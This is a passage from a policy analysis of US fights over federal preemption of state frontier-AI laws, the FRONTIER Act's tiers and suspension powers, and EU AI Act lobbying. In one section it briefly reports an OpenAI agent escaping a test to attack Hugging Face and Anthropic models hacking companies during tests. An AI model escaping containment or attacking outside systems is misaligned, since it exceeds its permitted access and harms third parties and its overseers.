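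Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

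Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order is consistent with his view, since it sent federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court instead of declaring them void. But it could still leave advocates worse off if Congress reaches no deal, because a state law is worth less to them if a court might strike it down or it might cost the state money.

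Colorado may be an example. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits could have encouraged legislators to weaken the law, but the timing alone can't prove it. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a similar legal argument, that existing federal rules override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

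The White House also pressured state legislators from its own party. In February 2026, it told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the state House. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop Fiefia from beating a sitting state senator in a primary that June, by 69.5% to 30.5%, though many things decide a local primary.

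On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework recommending that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed its emphasis on American leadership, while EPIC called the framework "light on protection". Pro-family groups had said they could support the framework if it brought age checks and protection from chatbots, so it might have drawn them away from the alliance against the moratorium. But a standard meant to burden companies as little as possible gave AI safety advocates little reason to give up state laws on catastrophic risk.

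### Federal duties enter the bargain

The first serious offer to AI safety advocates came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use AI.

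In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire licensed auditors every six months. Breaking these rules could have cost up to $1 million a day. The transparency and audit duties, along with the preemption, would have expired after three years, so neither side would have made a permanent concession.

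Industry groups liked the draft more than advocates did. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists the trade groups Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council among the draft's supporters. The AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised its preemption. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought its duties did not justify preemption.

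State officials also objected. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the clause to challenge other state measures in court. Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026) reports that 36 state attorneys general opposed any broad preemption. It also cites polls by the Tech Oversight Project in which 56% of voters in Obernolte's district opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 63% in Trahan's took a similar view of their own state's protections. Few people favour "weakening" a safety law when asked, so the polls are weak evidence of how voters would judge the whole exchange.

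Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). As a single bill, it could have needed the attention of eight House committees. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. It covers any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its duties increase with a company's size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers, based on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

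| Tier | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; register; have an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Have a licensed outside body continually assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

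The assessments for the largest companies would go further than the audits in Illinois, which check only whether a company follows its own plan. The outside body would judge whether the plan and the safeguards were good enough, and would have to report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend a model. Under the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by finding again that the risk was imminent. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. None of the three state laws on frontier AI contains such a power, so the bill added a temporary,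 targeted pause to the policy tools under discussion.

The same section would protect companies by barring federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except as the section provides. Companies had reason to want this because the Trump administration had just used export controls to hold back two of Anthropic's models. Officials could still restrict a model on other grounds.

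The bill preempted state law on fewer subjects than the June draft did. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. They could still protect minors, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, so the clause appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new."

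Several groups that worried about the June draft liked this version better. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes representatives of nine organisations, including Encode, Secure AI and the conservative child-safety group Alliance for a Better Future, but not CCIA. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". A sponsor naturally picks friendly quotations, but even some of these came with reservations, such as Nathan Calvin of Encode's comment that important issues remained.

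ARI was less satisfied. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would begin at once, while the market for outside assessors would take years to build. The bill's text supports him on the order of events. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies would not have to hire an assessor until at least a year after officials licensed the first suitable one. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, also wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready. This looks like one of the easier disputes to settle, since companies would still get a single rulebook if preemption were delayed.

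Carson's objection that the preemption had no end date, unlike the three-year freeze in June, is harder to settle. Trahan's summary includes no end date either, but Fiefia still described a three-year provision in December. If Carson is right, the sponsors would preempt fewer state laws than in June, but permanently. An advocate who expects much more capable models within three years could reasonably prefer the June version.

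He also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is only partly fair, because the bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially. However, this is narrower than a right to report any breach of the law, and it would not stop an employer from punishing someone who used it. The June draft included whistleblower protections, which may have gone into another of the 11 bills.

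The narrower clause might have reduced industry's enthusiasm for the bill. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers complained about clashing state laws on age checks and personal data, and about states defining AI products differently. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of those differences in place. Each state law that the sponsors preserved to win over advocates made the deal less useful to companies with problems like these.

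| Offer | State laws affected | What advocates would get | Supporters | Opponents or critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI laws, for ten years | No federal duties | Technology companies | State officials, child-safety groups, unions, AI safety advocates |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws that federal lawyers challenge | No federal duties | Technology industry | Democrats, some Trump supporters, EPIC |
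| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that a national standard would replace | A "minimally burdensome" standard | CCIA | EPIC |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits every six months | Two software and technology trade groups | ARI, AFL-CIO, Public Citizen, 203 state lawmakers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Similar duties, stricter assessments for the largest companies, emergency orders | Encode, Secure AI, Alliance for a Better Future | ARI unless amended |

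### How 2026 changed the cost of no deal

The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that the agent that escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face was its own. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during security tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) connects these incidents to a wider debate in Washington about how to control frontier AI.

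Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan had spent the previous seven weeks revising the FRONTIER Act, so the escape can't explain most of the bill, but it gave them a better argument for passing it. A statement in her office's announcement called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". In a comment quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), Bullock wrote that a bill this serious would have been "a pipe dream" not long before.

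Other members of Congress also made proposals that week. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill for testing frontier models before release. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Congress had more policy options to consider that summer, but the preemption dispute remained unresolved.

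In September, OpenAI pushed for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. This weakened the claim that the industry would accept only voluntary measures. The dispute about state laws remained, because a company can want strict federal rules partly to override stricter or more varied state ones. OpenAI had asked for federal preemption of state laws in 2025.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord could help or hinder a federal law. Members of Congress who dislike regulation can say that companies have already promised enough, which is the danger Yew and Judge described. But a company that has agreed to outside auditors will find it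 harder to tell Congress that auditing frontier AI is impossible.

The November elections then gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Democrats will hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments. Without a federal law, companies could therefore face more, and probably stricter, state laws on frontier AI.

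In the example with state law at 5, if both sides had good reason to expect the strictest state to move to 7 soon, their limits would each rise by 2 points. Industry's allies would accept a national law up to just under 9, and the advocates' allies would want one above 8. The range of laws acceptable to both would shift towards stricter rules but stay the same width.

The two sides may, however, have different expectations for state law. If advocates expect it to reach 7 while companies expect it to stay at 5, the advocates' allies will want a national law above 8 and industry's allies will refuse anything at 7 or above. No deal is then possible until one side changes its forecast. The election could easily have made their forecasts diverge, because it gave advocates new reasons for optimism while companies could still hope that the courts, Trump or the other priorities of new state legislatures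 would protect them.

The election also affected the timetable. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Republicans had good reason to finish before they lost the House, but Democrats had less reason to hurry once they knew they would control the committees in January.

### Would floor preemption widen the range?

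On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill ahead of its full text, according to Targeted News Service. The new version replaces the July clause with floor preemption, under which states could keep stricter laws. Politico, cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting, and that developers would face disclosure and audit duties if they let AI do most of the work of creating its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

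Floor preemption addresses ARI's complaint about a federal ceiling. It also comes close to what Butler wants. He told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and rely on ordinary conflict preemption, which overrides state law only where it conflicts with federal law.

But a federal minimum standard, or floor, would deny companies much of what they wanted, because they could still face stricter rules in California or Illinois. Whether it widens the bargaining range depends on how much industry values a floor compared with full preemption. In the example with the strictest state at 5, suppose advocates lose nothing from a floor, because states can still go further.

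| Type of preemption | Value of one rulebook to industry | Industry's allies accept | Advocates' allies accept | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 points | Below 7 | Above 6 | 6–7 |
| Floor | 0.5 points | Below 5.5 | Above 5 | 5–5.5 |
| Floor | 1.5 points | Below 6.5 | Above 5 | 5–6.5 |

If companies think a federal floor is nearly worthless, the rewrite narrows the bargaining range. If they think most states will adopt the federal standard, the rewrite widens it, because advocates no longer need concessions to make up for losing future state laws. The second case is plausible because New York and Illinois followed California's text closely. A strong federal standard might give states less reason to write their own, even if they were free to.

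Companies would also want to know who decides whether a state law is "more protective". The comparison is often difficult. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an annual audit under Illinois law but not under the July bill. But a very large developer would face tougher scrutiny under the July bill than in Illinois. If courts had to settle such questions one by one, companies would lose some of the certainty that made a national law attractive.

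Democrats could pass the rewrite in the House in 2027 without any Republican votes, but to enact it they would also need at least four Republican senators to end debate, and then Trump's signature. Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements, including the September accord and a June order that set up voluntary reviews of new models.

Trahan could be making an opening offer and holding back full preemption to trade for Republican votes later. She might also have decided, after Lieu and others rejected her June draft, that her own party won't accept preemption of stricter state laws. Obernolte's position would help show which explanation is right. If he accepted a federal floor in return for a delay before states could add new rules, for instance, the two sides would have had room to bargain from the start. He told the Los Angeles Times that "50 different state requirements" for a product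 would be unworkable, which suggests he would want something substantial in exchange.

### Why blocking takes less agreement

The groups that defeated the moratorium only had to agree that they preferred the status quo. A governor could oppose the moratorium to defend state authority, a child-safety group to keep laws on chatbots, and an AI safety group to allow rules on catastrophic risk. None of them had to decide which rules Congress should pass, who should enforce them, or what should happen to state laws afterwards.

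To pass a law, supporters have to settle all three questions in one text that every veto player accepts, while opponents have to persuade only one veto player to refuse. If three veto players were each 80% likely to accept a compromise, and decided independently, all three would accept it only about 51% of the time.

The alliance was divided over the FRONTIER Act, which gave it a specific exchange to consider. The Alliance for a Better Future praised the bill, perhaps because it left state laws on minors alone. Encode and Secure AI thought it a clear improvement, while ARI wanted critical changes. Fiefia, one of the state lawmakers who had signed the June letter, continued to object to preemption. These groups agreed about the moratorium, but there is no reason to expect them to agree on a bill that gives each of them something different.

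Several advocates who block a law moved closer to a deal after the sponsors changed the text, which suggests that such advocates can be willing to compromise. ARI's campaign against the June draft may have helped to obtain those changes, but Trahan's office says that many stakeholders gave feedback, and the published reactions don't show whose feedback mattered. ARI has also kept asking for more since July. To tell whether it is bargaining or simply blocking, an observer would have to see how it responds to a bill that meets its stated objections, which Trahan's full text might do.

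Slow procedures and disputes within Congress also explain some of the delay. The House Science Committee approved the bills it received from the June draft in the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, even though they were less contested than preemption. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". House Democrats were also arguing about whether to create a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their authority. Such disputes could defeat a bill even if every outside group supported it.

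Members of Congress cooperated more easily on AI issues that did not involve overriding state laws. In November, the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported using the annual defence bill to restrict AI chip exports. Preemption was not the only difference between export restrictions and a national AI law, because a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had also increased the pressure to act on exports. That month, more than two dozen House members from both parties also formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

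Even so, none of the three speakers at the 1 December panel predicted a comprehensive law within a year. Fiefia and Butler doubted one would pass, and Schruers expected some federal action but wasn't sure how much. Fiefia thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he still plans to reintroduce his own frontier AI bill in the Utah legislature in 2027.

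## How did bargaining differ in the European Union?

While Congress was arguing over a national AI law, the European Union was amending the AI law it already had. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, must then both approve it. Approval in the Council normally takes at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, so they can block a law with the help of any fourth government. A company that persuades its home government therefore gains a vote in the Council, which can block the law.

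Campaign money matters less in the European Union than in the United States. Members of the European Parliament usually win seats through party lists, and Europe has no equivalent of super PACs, so companies put their money into lobbying. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a research group critical of large companies, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules of all kinds. In the United States, the super PAC Leading the Future alone spent at least $54 million on one election.

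### What companies and other groups wanted

*The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform* (Justo-Hanani, 2022) traces the AI Act to 2017, when the EU began developing a common policy to tighten control of AI and protect consumers and fundamental rights. Concern about present harms therefore shaped the law years before ChatGPT, and rules for the most advanced models were added late. California's SB 1047, by contrast, focused on catastrophic risk from the start.

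In 2020, a year before publishing its draft, the Commission asked the public what the law should do. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, used the replies to compare businesses with other organisations. Of the 1,216 replies, they excluded 460 from unidentified senders, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. Companies and business associations sent about 40% of the remaining 505.

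Respondents rated six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and safety risks, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They used the same scale to rate six possible legal requirements, including record-keeping, human oversight and clear liability rules. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of six ratings to give each organisation one score for concern and one for how strict it wanted the law to be. The table shows the average scores that their statistical model predicts.

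| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses worried less than everyone else and wanted laxer rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements above 4. Technology companies seemed less worried than other businesses but supported requirements about as strongly. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. Predicted business support for requirements fell from 4.4 where the sector was weakest to 4.1 where it was strongest.

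Respondents could easily give high scores because the questions listed principles without specifying what a company would have to do. They disagreed more in their written comments. The European arm of CCIA, the trade group that later backed preemption in Washington, warned that strict liability "would have a chilling effect on innovation". PICUM, a migrants' rights group, wanted a trusted outsider, rather than the companies themselves, to check compliance. Liability and outside checks later became two of the hardest issues to negotiate in the American states too.

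The organisations also chose whether to reply, so they may not represent everyone with an interest in AI. None of the twelve questions was about general-purpose models, which caused the worst dispute three years later.

### The fight over general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, can do many tasks and often underlies other companies' products. In June 2023, the Parliament voted to place binding duties on the developers of such models. About 150 business executives replied with an open letter calling for laxer rules. By the autumn, the Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, favoured a tiered approach that was strictest for "high-impact" models. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes requirements that developers try to break a model's safeguards before release and have outsiders audit it afterwards.

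In November, France, Germany and Italry rejected this plan. Their joint paper supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that developers would have published data sheets giving their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies. Developers would have faced no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The law would have covered risky uses of AI but not the underlying models.

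Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, rejected his government's proposal. But he wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would need to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, as Meyer (2023) reports in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. The three governments also wanted developers to publish information. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what developers should disclose than about whether the law should require it.

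The Commission then acted as a broker. Its compromise text kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Both sides had good reasons to settle. European elections were due in June 2024, and the rules on foundation models were only one part of a much larger law, so a government that blocked the deal over them would have put the rest of the AI Act at risk. American state legislators risked less by rejecting a frontier AI bill because they mostly voted on frontier AI in separate bills.

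After 36 hours of talks in December, the negotiators agreed on two tiers of rules. All developers of general-purpose models would have transparency duties. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would also have to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects that the deal removed most of the binding duties the Parliament had proposed, and that only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold at the time.

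The three governments didn't get what they had asked for either. The remaining duties are binding, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### Did companies cause the reversal?

The evidence of influence is strongest in Germany. Corporate Europe Observatory counts 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha, a German AI startup, and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. In lobbying papers obtained by the campaign group LobbyControl, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI models, not the models themselves. The German government adopted the same position.

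The company's access and its request are both on record, which is better evidence of influence than a match between its wishes and the government's policy. But ministers might have reached this position anyway. In April 2023, before those meetings, an internal economy ministry memo had recommended that the ministry become more visible in AI. Backing a promising German company would have served that purpose even if the company had never asked.

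In France, Cédric O led the lobbying for Mistral, an AI startup founded in April 2023. He had been President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022 and had called for more regulation in that role. His new job may explain why he changed his mind, but it doesn't explain the government's position. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another startup, wrote after a dinner with Macron that he could say something one week and see the state announce something based on it the next. Participants rarely describe their own influence this way, but Polu's remark doesn't mention the AI Act.

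Other groups lobbied on the opposite side. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, publicly criticised O for lobbying on his former portfolio. Meyer also reports that Europe's creative industries supported rules on foundation models, largely to find out what data developers had trained on. Like the American alliance against the moratorium, these groups backed the same policy for different reasons.

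Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. For members of the Parliament, the figure was 66%, up from 56% in 2019–2022, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Companies had more access than anyone else, but the Parliament still voted for binding duties in 2023 and defended them that November.

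A more serious allegation is that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. In February 2024, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether the startup had been a front. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that large American companies had lobbied less towards the end of the negotiations. This drop would be consistent with a secret arrangement, but also with Olson's theory of collective action, since Microsoft had little reason to pay for lobbying that Mistral was already doing. Neither the drop in lobbying nor the timing of the investment shows whether the allegation is true.

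### The code of practice

The AI Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply. Because the code is technical and few people pay attention to it, it should have been easier for companies to influence than the law.

Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies of weakening the code. The groups concluded that the companies had enjoyed "structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. Pressure on the Commission is well documented, but the companies' better access to the drafters doesn't show which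 duties the drafters dropped as a result. The accusation also comes from groups that already believed companies had captured the AI Act.

In July 2025, as officials presented the final draft, some companies wanted to delay the law itself. Dozens of startups signed an open letter asking the EU to pause enforcement of the AI Act. Founders of Mistral and other AI companies made a similar appeal alongside Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy, according to BeBeez, a business news site. The Act's duties on general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August.

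### A delay and two bans

A year later, companies did get a delay for another part of the law. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in late 2025 to make the AI Act easier for businesses to follow. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. The changes mainly concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing.

| Change | Who asked for it | Evidence of influence |
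|---|---|---|
| Duties on most high-risk systems start in December 2027 instead of August 2026; duties on AI in regulated products start in August 2028 | Companies, some national governments, the Commission | A match with companies' requests, but officials had other reasons |
| The AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery | Siemens, ASML, the German chancellor, the Parliament | Public requests and a public promise before the deal |
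| Bans on AI tools that create sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | The Parliament | Absent from the Commission's draft and added during negotiations |
| A strict limit remains on using sensitive personal data to look for bias | The Parliament and the Council | They reversed the Commission's proposal to loosen it |

The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and that governments had been slow to set up national authorities. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that member states shared industry's doubts about being ready. Even a supporter of the rules could therefore have wanted a delay. Legislators also chose fixed dates instead of waiting for the standards, so companies can't gain more time if the standards are late again.

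The change on machinery is better evidence of influence. Siemens and ASML, a Dutch chip-equipment maker, had called for it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that a month before the deal, Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised German chief executives that he would push to exempt industry where possible.

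The Parliament's lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari, denied that this was a concession to Germany alone, saying that many European companies had complained, Agence Europe reported. She was disputing which companies had influence more than whether companies had any. She had wanted to move 12 product laws out of the Act's direct scope, but the Council agreed to move only the one on machinery. The Commission can still add safety requirements for AI in machines, so the manufacturers didn't escape regulation altogether.

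The bans responded partly to sexual images that xAI's chatbot Grok had generated. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* describes the bans as part of a trade. The left, a minority in the Parliament, used its influence to ban "nudifier" apps and made concessions on relief for industry. It expected the Commission and the national governments to block the industrial exemptions, which they mostly did, except for machinery. The Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

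Neither side was satisfied. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement in places. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can now carry out inspections and impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover while a violation continues, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

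### Bargaining without super PACs

Much of the bargaining in Europe resembled that in the American states, although no super PAC made threats there. Governor Hochul rewrote New York's bill after the legislature had passed it, and three European governments demanded a weaker EU text when it was nearly finished. Both compromises put the heaviest duties on a few large developers. Europe's left accepted relief for industry along with a ban on nudifier apps, much as American pro-family groups were willing to accept preemption in return for child protections. Executives can therefore weaken a bill at a late stage, and coalitions can trade across issues, without any threat of campaign spending.

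The clearest difference was in the political threat to individual legislators. Voss could oppose his own government without facing anything like the $8 million campaign against Alex Bores. Elections still affected bargaining in Europe, however. In 2023, the Parliament wanted stricter rules than the three governments did, but by 2026, after an election gave the left wing only a minority of seats, it wanted more exemptions for industry than the Council would accept.

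Europe also avoided most of the American dispute over preemption. The AI Act was meant from the start to set common rules for all 27 countries, and national governments voted on those rules in the Council. American states have no vote on a federal law that would override their own. The 203 state lawmakers who opposed the Great American AI Act could only write to Congress, while France, Germany and Italy could demand changes in return for their votes.

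## What would show that concentrated advocacy narrows negotiation?

Bills in California, New York and the European Union all became weaker after companies objected to them. Critics of industry would expect that sequence, but legislators also drop provisions for reasons unrelated to lobbying. To separate the effect of lobbying from other causes, researchers would have to measure how concentrated the advocacy on a bill was and how many options dropped out of the negotiation. They could then compare that bill with similar ones that faced less concentrated advocacy.

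### Measuring concentration

One simple measure of concentration is the sum of squared shares, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. If three groups supply 60%, 20% and 20% of the money spent on lobbying over a bill, the sum is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. If each supplies a third, it is 0.33. If one group paid for everything, the sum would be 1 even if the group spent only $1,000, so researchers also need to record total spending.

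The result depends heavily on whether researchers count groups or donors. Suppose five AI safety groups spend equal amounts on a bill. The concentration index for groups is 0.2. If one donor supplies 80% of their combined money and four others supply 5% each, the index for donors is 0.65. The index for donors would also be higher if one company paid most of the dues of five trade associations that spent equal amounts.

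Figures on AI advocacy have this problem too. Coefficient Giving made a little over 70% of the AI safety grants in one tally for 2025, which would add about 0.5 to a concentration index of funders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 of the 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI that year, which would add less than 0.001 to a concentration index of lobbyists. These figures don't show that only the safety side is concentrated, because most of the grants paid for things other than lobbying, and the lobbyist index counts every company separately even when many of them want the same thing.

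If all corporate interests counted as one bloc, they would have 82% of the lobbyist-client pairs in Public Citizen's count, and the index would be at least 0.67. But that would overstate how united companies are, since they disagreed about Illinois's audits, for instance. A fairer rule would combine organisations, whether safety groups or companies, only if they share money, staff or draft text.

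Researchers should also calculate the index for lobbying contacts, because money may be the wrong thing to count. *Contributions, Lobbying, and Committee Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* used interviews and a survey of lobbyists to study two controversial issues. The number of lobbying contacts from each side explained committee votes best, particularly in the Ways and Means Committee. A small group that speaks to a bill's sponsor every day could therefore have more influence than its budget suggests.

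### Measuring narrowing

The simplest way to measure narrowing is to count the policy tools still under consideration when a bill is introduced, after each committee and floor vote, and when the governor or president decides whether to sign it. A tool could count as under consideration if it appears in the current text or in an amendment that a legislator has formally proposed. The counters should not know who lobbied on which bill, because they might otherwise see narrowing where they expect it.

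Another measure is the distance between the parties' stated limits. If a legislative majority says it will accept nothing below 3 on the scale from 0 to 10, and the governor says he or she will accept nothing above 6, the distance is 3. If their limits later move to 4 and 5, the distance is 1. Negotiators often bluff, so researchers should compare what each party said with what it finally accepted. If a governor threatens to veto anything above 4 and then signs a law at 5, the governor's real limit was at least 5 all along, unless something changed it after the threat.

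Counting tools would nearly always make industry look like the side that narrows negotiation, because AI companies mostly ask for fewer tools and AI safety advocates mostly ask for more. But safety advocates can also rule out compromises by persuading legislators to refuse any law that lacks a tool they want.

Counting combinations of tools would treat the two sides more equally. The six tools can form 63 laws, each with at least one tool. If companies make liability unacceptable, 31 of these remain possible. If advocates make legislators refuse any law without audits, 32 remain, although all six tools are still live. If both succeed, 16 remain. This measure is rough because some combinations, such as a pause with no disclosure, were never likely.

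Neither count would change if legislators cut a maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Researchers should record such shifts towards weaker rules separately.

### An invented comparison

Suppose researchers follow frontier AI bills in two groups of states, and every bill starts with six policy tools open to negotiation. In the first group, a concentrated coalition gets involved after the bills are introduced. In the second, advocacy stays dispersed.

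| States | Live tools at introduction | Live tools at the final vote | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated advocacy arrives | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Advocacy stays dispersed | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Estimated effect of concentrated advocacy | | | −2 |

Bills in the second group lost one tool without any concentrated advocacy, so researchers would expect the first group to have lost one anyway and would attribute only the other two to the coalition. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have lost the same number of tools without the coalition. Researchers can partly check this assumption by looking at how earlier AI bills fared in the same states.

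The comparison also needs enough states. With only two, the state with the coalition would have the larger loss half the time by chance, assuming no ties. With eight states, four of them facing a coalition, those four would have the four largest losses by chance only once in 70 times, because there are 70 ways to choose four states from eight.

Finding enough comparable bills would be difficult. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a policy group that disputes the White House's account of state AI laws, cites MultiState's count of 1,136 AI-related state bills in 2025. States enacted 136 of them. Only 26 directly regulated AI companies, and laws on frontier AI are even less common.

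Researchers also disagree about which bills are AI bills. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* counts 1,116 AI bills from 2020 to 2025, fewer than MultiState found in 2025 alone. Anyone running the comparison should therefore choose which bills to include before looking at the results.

### How the comparison could mislead

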